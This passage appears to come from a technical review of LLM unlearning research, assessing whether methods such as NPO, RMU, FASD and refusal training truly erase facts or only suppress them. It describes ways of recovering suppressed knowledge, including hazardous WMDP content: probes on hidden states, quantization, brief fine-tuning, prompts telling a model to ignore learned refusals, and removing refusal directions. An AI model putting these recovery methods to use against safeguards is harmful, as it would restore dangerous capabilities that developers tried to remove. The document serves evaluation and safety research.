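Under either definition, the test is not evidence of anti-knowledge, because it compares forgotten facts with unrelated ones rather than true answers with false answers to the same question. Even before unlearning, the models separated the two groups almost perfectly, presumably because the topics differ. A simple, direct test would compute the likelihood of each true answer and of three plausible false ones, then count how often the true answer was the least likely.

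### Comparing the whole distribution

A test that measures only the true answer's probability can also miss oddities in the rest of the model's output. Suppose a model that was never trained on an author's birthplace assigns 10% to each of ten cities, while an unlearned model assigns 91% to one wrong city and 1% to each of the other nine, including the true one. The unlearned model passes the test because it gives the true city less probability than the first model does, even though its strong preference for one wrong city doesn't resemble ignorance.

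*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a metric for this problem called FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence). It samples answers from both the unlearned model and the retrained reference model, then compares the likelihoods the two models assign to them. In the example, the average gap in log-likelihood is about 1.85 on the reference model's answers and 1.80 on the unlearned model's. Both gaps would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

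On TOFU, methods with nearly ideal scores on the usual measures failed this comparison, and many unlearned models were further from the reference than the original model was. We would expect this if gradient ascent keeps lowering a fact's probability after it has fallen to the level of a guess.

FADE would also penalise a model that refuses, since a retrained model rarely does. A poor score therefore can't distinguish a model that retains a fact but doesn't output it from one that has lost the fact and responds that it doesn't know. A perfect score doesn't establish removal either, since the bilingual model matched its English-only reference and then quickly relearned Korean.

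### Reading the fact from hidden states

A token's hidden state at a layer is the list of activations that the layer computes for it. The output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to get the logits, so some of the information in that state may not affect the probabilities. For example, if a fact shifts the state in a direction that raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change.

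Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into a pair of bounds. Let s² be the variance of the signal that carries the fact along such a direction, and τ² the variance of the noise. Let ε measure how unevenly a step of length one in that direction changes the logits. If the signal follows a bell curve, then

Information in the output ≤ ε² × s²

Information in the hidden state ≥ ½ ln(1 + s²/τ²)

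With s² = 4, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the output reveals at most 0.0004 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits), while the hidden state holds at least 0.80 nats. The proof shows that a fact can be present in the hidden state and nearly undetectable in the output, but only experiments can show whether gradient ascent produces this arrangement.

To look for hidden facts, the researchers trained probes, small models that each take one layer's hidden states as input. Each probe started as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer. They trained it to produce the answers to 80% of the forgotten questions, then tested it on the other 20%. For example, when asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a Llama 2 model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

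On the news benchmark, probes at the last few layers recovered more than the model stated after gradient difference. This is not very surprising, because gradient difference had lowered the model's own score on these questions only from 63.7 to 53.4. The results on the hazardous biology benchmark are more informative, because a language model acting as judge found almost nothing hazardous in the written answers after gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, yet the probes recovered substantial content from the hidden states of all three models.

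How much a probe recovers also depends on the kind of probe. Li and colleagues found that a linear probe, which only had to choose between multiple-choice options, recovered little from the RMU model. Probes that produced full answers recovered more from it than from most of the other models.

Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't probe a refusal-trained model. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 13 unlearning methods, including both gradient ascent and training on "I do not know" answers. They found that unlearned models tended to retain the target facts in their middle layers while processing a question, and could still recall paraphrased answers. They offer both findings as reasons why a model that has unlearned one wording of a fact can often still answer a rephrased question, or one that depends on the same fact. For example, a model that has unlearned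 who Prince Charles's son is may still answer a question about the son's birthday.

### What a probe can prove

When a probe recovers a fact, the information could come from the hidden states or from the probe's own training. On TOFU, a random split of the questions would put most authors in both the probe's training and test sets, which creates the same risk as a relearning test whose training and test facts aren't independent.

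A useful control would be to train the same probe on a model that had never seen the forget set. If the probe answered 40% of the held-out questions from the unlearned model and 35% from the control, only the difference of five percentage points would suggest leftover knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of the leakage they measured comes from knowledge that survived unlearning.

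If a probe with a good control recovers the fact from the hidden states, the fact wasn't removed, because those states are computed from the weights and the question. The fact still might not affect the model's replies, since later layers might not use the information the probe detects. A failed probe proves even less, because the fact could be stored in a form that this probe can't detect.

### Does a coherent direction mean knowledge?

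Peleg and colleagues looked for traces of knowledge without training a probe. They took a question about Harry Potter, replaced the names with invented ones such as "Alex Ryden", and subtracted the hidden state for the altered question from the hidden state for the original. They hypothesized that these differences point in similar directions when a model contains knowledge of the topic and in varied directions when it doesn't.

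They averaged the differences within each of ten batches and measured how closely the ten resulting directions agreed. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.32 for ten perpendicular directions. In all ten models they tested, agreement was higher for Harry Potter than for TOFU's fictional authors, whom none of the models knew. Llama 3 8B scored 0.90 for Harry Potter and 0.66 for the fictional authors.

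The choice of questions could explain this gap more simply. The Harry Potter questions repeatedly involve the same few characters, so the experimenters made much the same substitution each time. The TOFU questions came from a pool of nearly 200 authors, each with a different replacement name. That variety alone could scatter the differences, even in a model that knew every author. A fairer comparison would use many questions about one unknown author or about many unrelated known ones.

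After gradient ascent, agreement stayed high, going from 0.86 to 0.87 for Harry Potter in Llama 3 and from 0.87 to 0.94 in Qwen 2.5. The researchers conclude that gradient ascent mostly changes the output and leaves the internal geometry of a concept intact. But the researchers could recover almost nothing from these models. Worked examples in the prompt and activation steering didn't help, and a search for adversarial suffixes succeeded on only one question out of 45. The models may have been too damaged to output facts they still encoded, or the geometry may reflect familiarity with names more than knowledge of facts.

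Across all the methods, more scattered directions went with less recovery through worked examples, but a related measure of scatter in the same differences went with more recovery through steering, so a developer can't treat scatter as a general sign that a fact is gone.

### Moving hidden states into a model that knows the fact

Activation patching tests whether the rest of a network can use the information in a hidden state. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used three versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model: the full model, trained on all the TOFU authors, a model retrained without 10% of them, and an unlearned model.

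They give the full model a question and the true answer up to the point where the fact begins. At one layer, they replace its hidden states with those that the retrained model computes for the same text, and record how far the log-probability of the fact drops. Call this drop D_ret. It shows how much of the fact the full model holds at that layer and the retrained model lacks. They then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's hidden states and call the second drop D_unl. The share erased at that layer is

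Erasure = D_unl / D_ret, limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the fact is gone, the unlearned model's states should lower its probability as much as the retrained model's states do. If the fact is intact, the probability should hardly change, because the full model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's states. The final score is averaged across layers, with more weight on those with a larger D_ret, and then across facts.

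In one example, unlearning trained the model to prefer refusals to the true answer, that an author writes "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retrained model's states lowered the answer's average log-probability by 1.299, which cuts a probability to 27% of its previous value. The unlearned model's states lowered it by 0.299, which cuts a probability to 74%. The second drop in log-probability is 23% of the first, so unlearning had erased 23% of the fact at that layer.

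A common alternative, the logit lens, decodes a middle layer's hidden state by passing it straight to the output layer. With this method, the same fact appeared completely erased at layer 13. Unlearning had apparently changed the form of the hidden state so that the output layer could no longer decode it directly, but the full model's later layers still could.

The table shows each method's scores at its best setting, which the researchers chose using a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The third row shows a model retrained without the data on half of the authors in question.

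| Training | Pushes down the true answer? | Erasure score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 0.52 |
| Retraining without half of the authors | – | 0.50 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.62 |
| RMU | No, it scrambles activations | 0.67 |
| DPO with refusals preferred | Yes | 0.69 |

Gradient difference erased about twice as much as plain refusal training did, and about as much as retraining without half of the authors would. Both methods scored well below 0.77, the threshold that best separated 30 models trained on the forgotten authors from 30 models not trained on them.

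The two kinds of refusal training differ more from each other than either does from gradient difference. Of the two, only DPO also lowers the probability of the true answer, so the effect on hidden states seems to depend less on whether a model learns to refuse than on whether the training also acts on the fact itself.

Plain refusal training did erase answers to yes-or-no questions, which scored 0.62 in one refusal-trained model, while every other question type scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because "I don't know" negates a yes or no. The answer's position may be a simpler explanation, since "Yes" competes with the refusal at the start of the reply, while a name or book title usually comes later.

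These scores have limits as evidence of removal. The facts came from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than ones from pretraining. The upper limit of 1 also hides anti-knowledge, because the formula records complete erasure even when the unlearned model's states push the true answer far below the level that the retrained model's states produce. A damaged model with garbled states can earn a high score in the same way, so the researchers advise checking general abilities too.

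Patching proves only that the full model's later layers can use the fact, and the unlearned model's later layers may not be able to.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights at low precision to save memory, and this can accidentally undo unlearning. With four bits, for example, each weight must take one of 16 values.

Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0317. Both round to 0.03, so rounding erases the change to this weight. If unlearning moves every weight by 0.0005, only about 5% of them round to a different value. Eight bits allow 256 values, spaced about 17 times closer together, so about 85% of the weights would change.

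In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (ICLR 2025), Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to protect the model's other abilities, including gradient difference. At full precision, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the weights were rounded to four bits, the figure rose to 83%. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten texts, so the original weights must still have held that knowledge.

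Rounding may erase less of the unlearning than the count of unchanged weights suggests. The 5% of weights that change move by 0.01, 20 times as far as unlearning moved them, so the average shift is about the same as before rounding but much noisier. How much of the fact returns must depend on details such as how the weights are spread between the permitted values.

Lee and colleagues' later check found much smaller effects. They rounded their unlearned TOFU models to four bits and computed a stability score,

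Q = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

for each measure of forgetting, where 1 means no change. They averaged it over the models that had kept at least 80% of their usefulness and that the measure in question had classed as unlearned. Q was 0.97 for the share of an answer that the model could complete word for word, 0.92 for the likelihood of the true answers and 0.97 for the erasure score. A rise from 21% to 83% would give a Q of only 0.40.

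Some scores also fell after rounding, probably because rounding made the models write worse. An average near 1 suggests that rounding doesn't reliably bring facts back and that the result depends on the training settings, though individual models may still have recovered a lot. For most methods, Lee and colleagues tried learning rates up to five times their lowest, and larger steps are more likely to survive rounding.

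Zhang, Wang and colleagues based their remedy, SURE, on this idea. It uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. But unlearning that survives rounding may not have removed the knowledge. When Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly retrained models on a small part of the forgotten news articles, the SURE model's knowledge score returned to 49.5, almost the same as the retrained NPO model's 50.1.

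## Can forgetting and refusal be trained separately?

Forgetting and refusal are different effects of training if a developer can change each one without changing the other. Most of the evidence compares methods that differ in several ways at once. A cleaner test gives one model a separate loss for each effect and switches the losses off one at a time. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* and found that a model could learn to refuse while still knowing many of the answers. It could also stop stating the answers without learning to refuse.

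### One loss for the answer and one for the refusal

The experiments used models that take images as well as text. The researchers fine-tuned three of them on a benchmark of 500 invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, then tried to make the models forget 5% of these people. Their method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), combines three losses.

The first loss lowers the likelihood of the fact. It is the NPO loss applied only to the tokens that state the answer, such as "Jasper Norwood" in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". With β set to 0.4, a token's NPO weight falls slowly as the token becomes less likely, and is still about 0.27 when its probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value.

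The second loss teaches refusal. The model writes eight replies to each forget question. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same question, plus an instruction that it has no information about this person and should reply only that it doesn't know. The model learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities at each position in each reply.

The instruction doesn't erase the facts from the copy, however. If a reply already contains "Jasper", the copy tends to complete the name, so matching it would teach the model the answer again. The researchers therefore set the probability of the answer's tokens to zero and rescale the others. Suppose the copy gives "Norwood" 0.90, a comma 0.06 and a full stop 0.04. After masking, the comma has 0.60 and the full stop 0.40. The mask always blocks the first token of the answer, but blocks a later token only if the reply already contains the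 ones before it.

Because of this mask, the second loss both teaches refusal and makes the answer less likely. It trains the model to match a copy that gives the answer zero probability.

The third loss keeps the model answering questions about the retained people. For these questions, the frozen copy receives the correct answer, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions. An 8-billion-parameter model refused every retained question without this loss and about 1% with it.

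### Does 1.67% accuracy mean that the model forgot?

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, the smallest of the three models. GPT-4o-mini rated 50 replies for refusal quality, giving 5 for a fitting refusal, 1 or 2 for a wrong guess and 0 for the correct answer.

| Training | Multiple-choice accuracy, forgotten people (%) | Overlap with true answers in free replies | Refusal quality (0–5) | Multiple-choice accuracy, retained people (%) |
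|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 0.597 | – | 42.20 |
| Gradient difference | 49.17 | 0.584 | 0.16 | 44.06 |
| NPO | 48.33 | 0.522 | 0.18 | 42.49 |
| FASD | 1.67 | 0.000 | 5.00 | 43.97 |

Gradient difference didn't teach the model to refuse, but it hardly made the model forget anything either. A refusal quality of 0.16 means that most replies still gave the correct answer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger run of gradient difference would do. The baseline figures should also be treated with some caution, because the paper's tables for the 8-billion-parameter model are inconsistent. After plain gradient ascent, the model's accuracy on forgotten people is 52.5% in one table, but the other implies 22.5%.

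FASD's score of 1.67% means two correct answers out of 120, while blind guessing would give about 30. The model could refuse, and refusals counted as wrong, so it may have scored this low only because it refused nearly every question.

Chen and colleagues set a stricter condition for forgetting. A model that has to choose an option should not consistently rank the true answer first. Ranking it last would also fail the condition, because that would be anti-knowledge. They report no forced-choice results for the 4-billion-parameter model, so the 1.67% doesn't show whether it meets this condition.

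The test used Qwen3-VL-8B, which was told to reply with a single letter. The four letters were then ranked by probability. The table shows how many of the 120 true answers ranked first, second, third and fourth.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| After FASD | 19 | 36 | 36 | 29 |

After FASD, the true answer came last 29 times, almost exactly as often as expected by chance. The original model's ranking provides about 0.71 bits of information per question, and the ranking after FASD provides about 0.04. With only 120 questions, even random rankings would appear to provide about 0.02 bits.

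Blind guessing would produce 19 or fewer first places only about 1% of the time, so 19 is unusually low. The order of the options seems to explain this. When the researchers moved every option through all four positions, average accuracy was 27.7%, close to chance. The larger model meets the condition on this test.

But the first loss acts on the written name, not on the letter, and nothing in that loss keeps it from making "Jasper Norwood" less likely than other names. The training settings include a floor of −12 on the answer's log-probability, but that is about six in a million and may still be far below the probability of a comparable wrong name. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the probabilities of true and false written answers, where anti-knowledge is more likely to appear.

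### Refusing without forgetting

The researchers also made the original 8-billion-parameter model refuse without changing its weights. In one control, they instructed the model in the prompt to answer with exactly "I don't know". In the other, they added a steering vector to the activations in the last layer while the model wrote its reply. They computed this vector from 32 questions, as the average difference between the activations when the model had to refuse and when it had to answer.

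| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy when free to refuse (%) | Replied exactly "I don't know" (%) | Forced-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67 | 0 | 64.17 |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 100 | 43.33 |
| Refusal steering | 0 | 92.5 | 45.83 |
| FASD | 5.00 | 70.0 | 15.83 |

Both controls scored zero when they could refuse, which would look like perfect forgetting. When they had to pick a letter, they scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the knowledge was still accessible.

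The controls also show a weakness of the forced-choice test. Their weights still held everything the original model knew, yet their forced-choice accuracy was about 20 points lower, a loss of roughly half the original model's advantage over guessing. A strong push towards refusal can evidently disturb the choice between answer letters. Some of the drop after FASD may have the same cause, so the low score doesn't directly measure how much knowledge is gone.

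### Switching off one loss at a time

Versions of FASD with one part missing give the clearest evidence that the effects are separate. The last column shows how well free-form replies avoid revealing the true answer, where 5 means they reveal nothing.

| Version of FASD | Accuracy when free to refuse (%) | Forced-choice accuracy (%) | Refusal quality (0–5) | Concealment (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
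| Complete | 5.00 | 15.83 | 4.42 | 4.90 |
| Without the answer loss | 42.50 | 50.00 | 4.10 | 4.90 |
| Without the refusal loss | 53.33 | 58.33 | 1.09 | 4.88 |
| Without the mask | 16.67 | 21.67 | 4.50 | 4.90 |

When trained without the answer loss, the model refused open questions well but still picked the right multiple-choice letter half the time. Without the refusal loss, it almost never revealed the answer in its own words, but it made something up instead of declining. Lowering a fact's likelihood therefore doesn't automatically teach refusal. However, the answer loss in this experiment is a form of NPO, so the result applies to gradient difference only by analogy.

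The answer loss and the refusal loss don't act independently on multiple-choice accuracy. Compared with the original model, the answer loss without the refusal loss lowered forced-choice accuracy by about 6 points, and the refusal loss without the answer loss lowered it by about 14. Using both lowered it by 48 points, far more than the sum, possibly because accuracy changes only when another option becomes more likely than the true one. Two losses that are each too weak to cause that could cause it together. The mask may also contribute, because it makes the refusal loss lower the answer's likelihood.

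### Were the facts still there after FASD?

Chen and colleagues tried to recover the answers by changing the prompts, including rewording them and telling the model to ignore any learned refusals. Accuracy stayed below 4%. It was 1.67% when they started the model's reply with "The correct answer is:", which they argue bypasses refusal entirely. If it did, the model would have been choosing among four options and scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing, which would mean unlearning had trained it to avoid correct answers. More likely, the model completed the sentence with a refusal, in which case the test doesn't show whether the facts were removed.

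The result is less favourable on the benchmark's own test set, which contains reworded questions and altered photographs of the forgotten people. The 8-billion-parameter model still answered 40% of these questions correctly after FASD, compared with about 61% before. Refusals counted as wrong here too, so the model may have known more than 40% of the answers. The smaller model scored only 7.5%, but we can't separate forgetting from refusal without a forced choice.

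The researchers didn't test whether further training would recover the facts. Lee, Foote and colleagues slowed relearning by distilling an unlearned model's outputs into a new network, whereas FASD uses distillation to train a small set of added weights on top of the model that already holds the facts. If a developer released those weights as a separate file, anyone could recover the original model by leaving them out. Merging them into the main weights prevents this, but we don't know whether further training could still bring the facts back. FASD is therefore evidence that forgetting and refusal can be trained separately and that facts can be suppressed more strongly, but it isn't evidence that the facts are removed.

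### Refusals from a reward or a filter

A developer can also train refusal without a loss that targets the fact. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model which questions to refuse and which to answer. Chen and colleagues group it with methods that shape refusal directly, and argue that such methods change only the model's expressed behaviour. They didn't test RULE, so their argument is about this type of method in general.

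The argument is reasonable, because a suitable refusal receives the same reward whether or not the weights still hold the answer. Such training might weaken the fact as a side effect, but only a recovery test could show that.

Yang and colleagues separate the effects differently. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, training changes how the model responds to forgotten material, and a program outside the model supplies the refusal. The training uses a quantity called energy,

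E = −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

where the z's are the logits of all n tokens in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer. They train the model to have high energy on the forget set and low energy on the retain set, with limits calculated from the original model's logits. When someone asks a question, the program averages the five highest energies in the model's reply. If the average is above a threshold, it replaces the reply with a prepared refusal.

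The model therefore doesn't need to be trained to refuse. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the program and read its original reply, so protection then depends entirely on what training did to the fact.

A model could satisfy the energy loss and still give the true answer, because subtracting 5 from every logit raises the energy by 5 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In practice, the answers did become less likely. On TOFU, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 9.48 out of 10 on a combined measure of forgetting, against 7.57 after gradient difference. The measure is a harmonic mean of four scores, so a result of 9.48 is possible only if the score for the probability of paraphrased answers was at most 0.18.

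On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the filter also detected all the questions about forgotten material, even in prompts designed to get around safeguards. The comparison of answer quality is less informative because the judge was told to reward replies that take the form of a refusal, which favors the prepared refusals.

Yang and colleagues tested this method against further training by training the unlearned model on the forgotten data for one pass, and they report very little loss of performance. They attribute this to stable energy scores, which let the system keep refusing. But the filter may have survived while the model still held the fact. One pass is also a weaker attack than Deeb and Roger's retraining. A stronger test would remove the filter and then apply Deeb and Roger's method.

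### Adding or removing refusals while keeping the forgetting

A third way to separate the effects is to change a model's refusals while it forgets. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with two variants of RMU. One adds a chosen direction to the model's activations on forget text, and the other removes the part of the activations along that direction. Both keep the activations on retain text near their original values.

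The refusal direction came from a simple classifier trained to tell the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. Its effects were compared with those of a random direction in Llama 3 8B. The hazardous-knowledge column averages results on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP.

| Change during unlearning | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Hazardous knowledge (%) | MMLU (%) |
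|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.8 | 98.1 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| Add random direction | 4.8 | – | 34.0 | 62.7 |
| Add refusal direction | 100.0 | – | 31.8 | 62.5 |
| Remove random direction | – | 98.1 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Remove refusal direction | – | 1.9 | 38.4 | 55.1 |

Adding either direction lowered hazardous knowledge by a similar amount, but only the refusal direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the refusal direction also lowered hazardous knowledge, but it almost eliminated refusals and lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly nine points. Accuracy on forgotten material can therefore fall whether refusals rise or fall. ReVa, which also moves activations towards a refusal vector, shows the same pattern.

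The experiment didn't measure refusals on the forgotten questions. The model that refused 100% of harmless requests had become useless as an assistant, yet it kept nearly all its MMLU score because MMLU answers are single letters. A developer would need the model to refuse only questions about the forgotten subject, which this result doesn't demonstrate.

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge, and their recovery tests support this. They used Zephyr-7B, which scored 63.9% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. In one test, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on just five samples from the forget set, and in another, they cancelled the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations.

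| Unlearned version of Zephyr | Biology accuracy after unlearning (%) | After fine-tuning on five samples (%) | After cancelling the difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction added | 26.8 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
| Refusal direction added | 26.2 | 44.8 | 62.5 |
| Truthfulness direction added | 29.7 | 25.3 | 62.8 |
| Refusal direction removed | 48.3 | 61.5 | 60.6 |

Most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights, as in Łucki and colleagues' five-example test of RMU. It came back both in the model with an added refusal direction and in the model with its refusal direction removed. Forgetting and refusal were separate effects here, but the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

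A single recovery test can miss knowledge that a model still has. Fine-tuning didn't restore the biology score of the model with an added truthfulness direction, which the researchers had derived from true and false answers. This may be because fine-tuning also lowered the model's MMLU score from 54.9% to 47.4%. Cancelling the difference in activations restored almost all of the biology knowledge.
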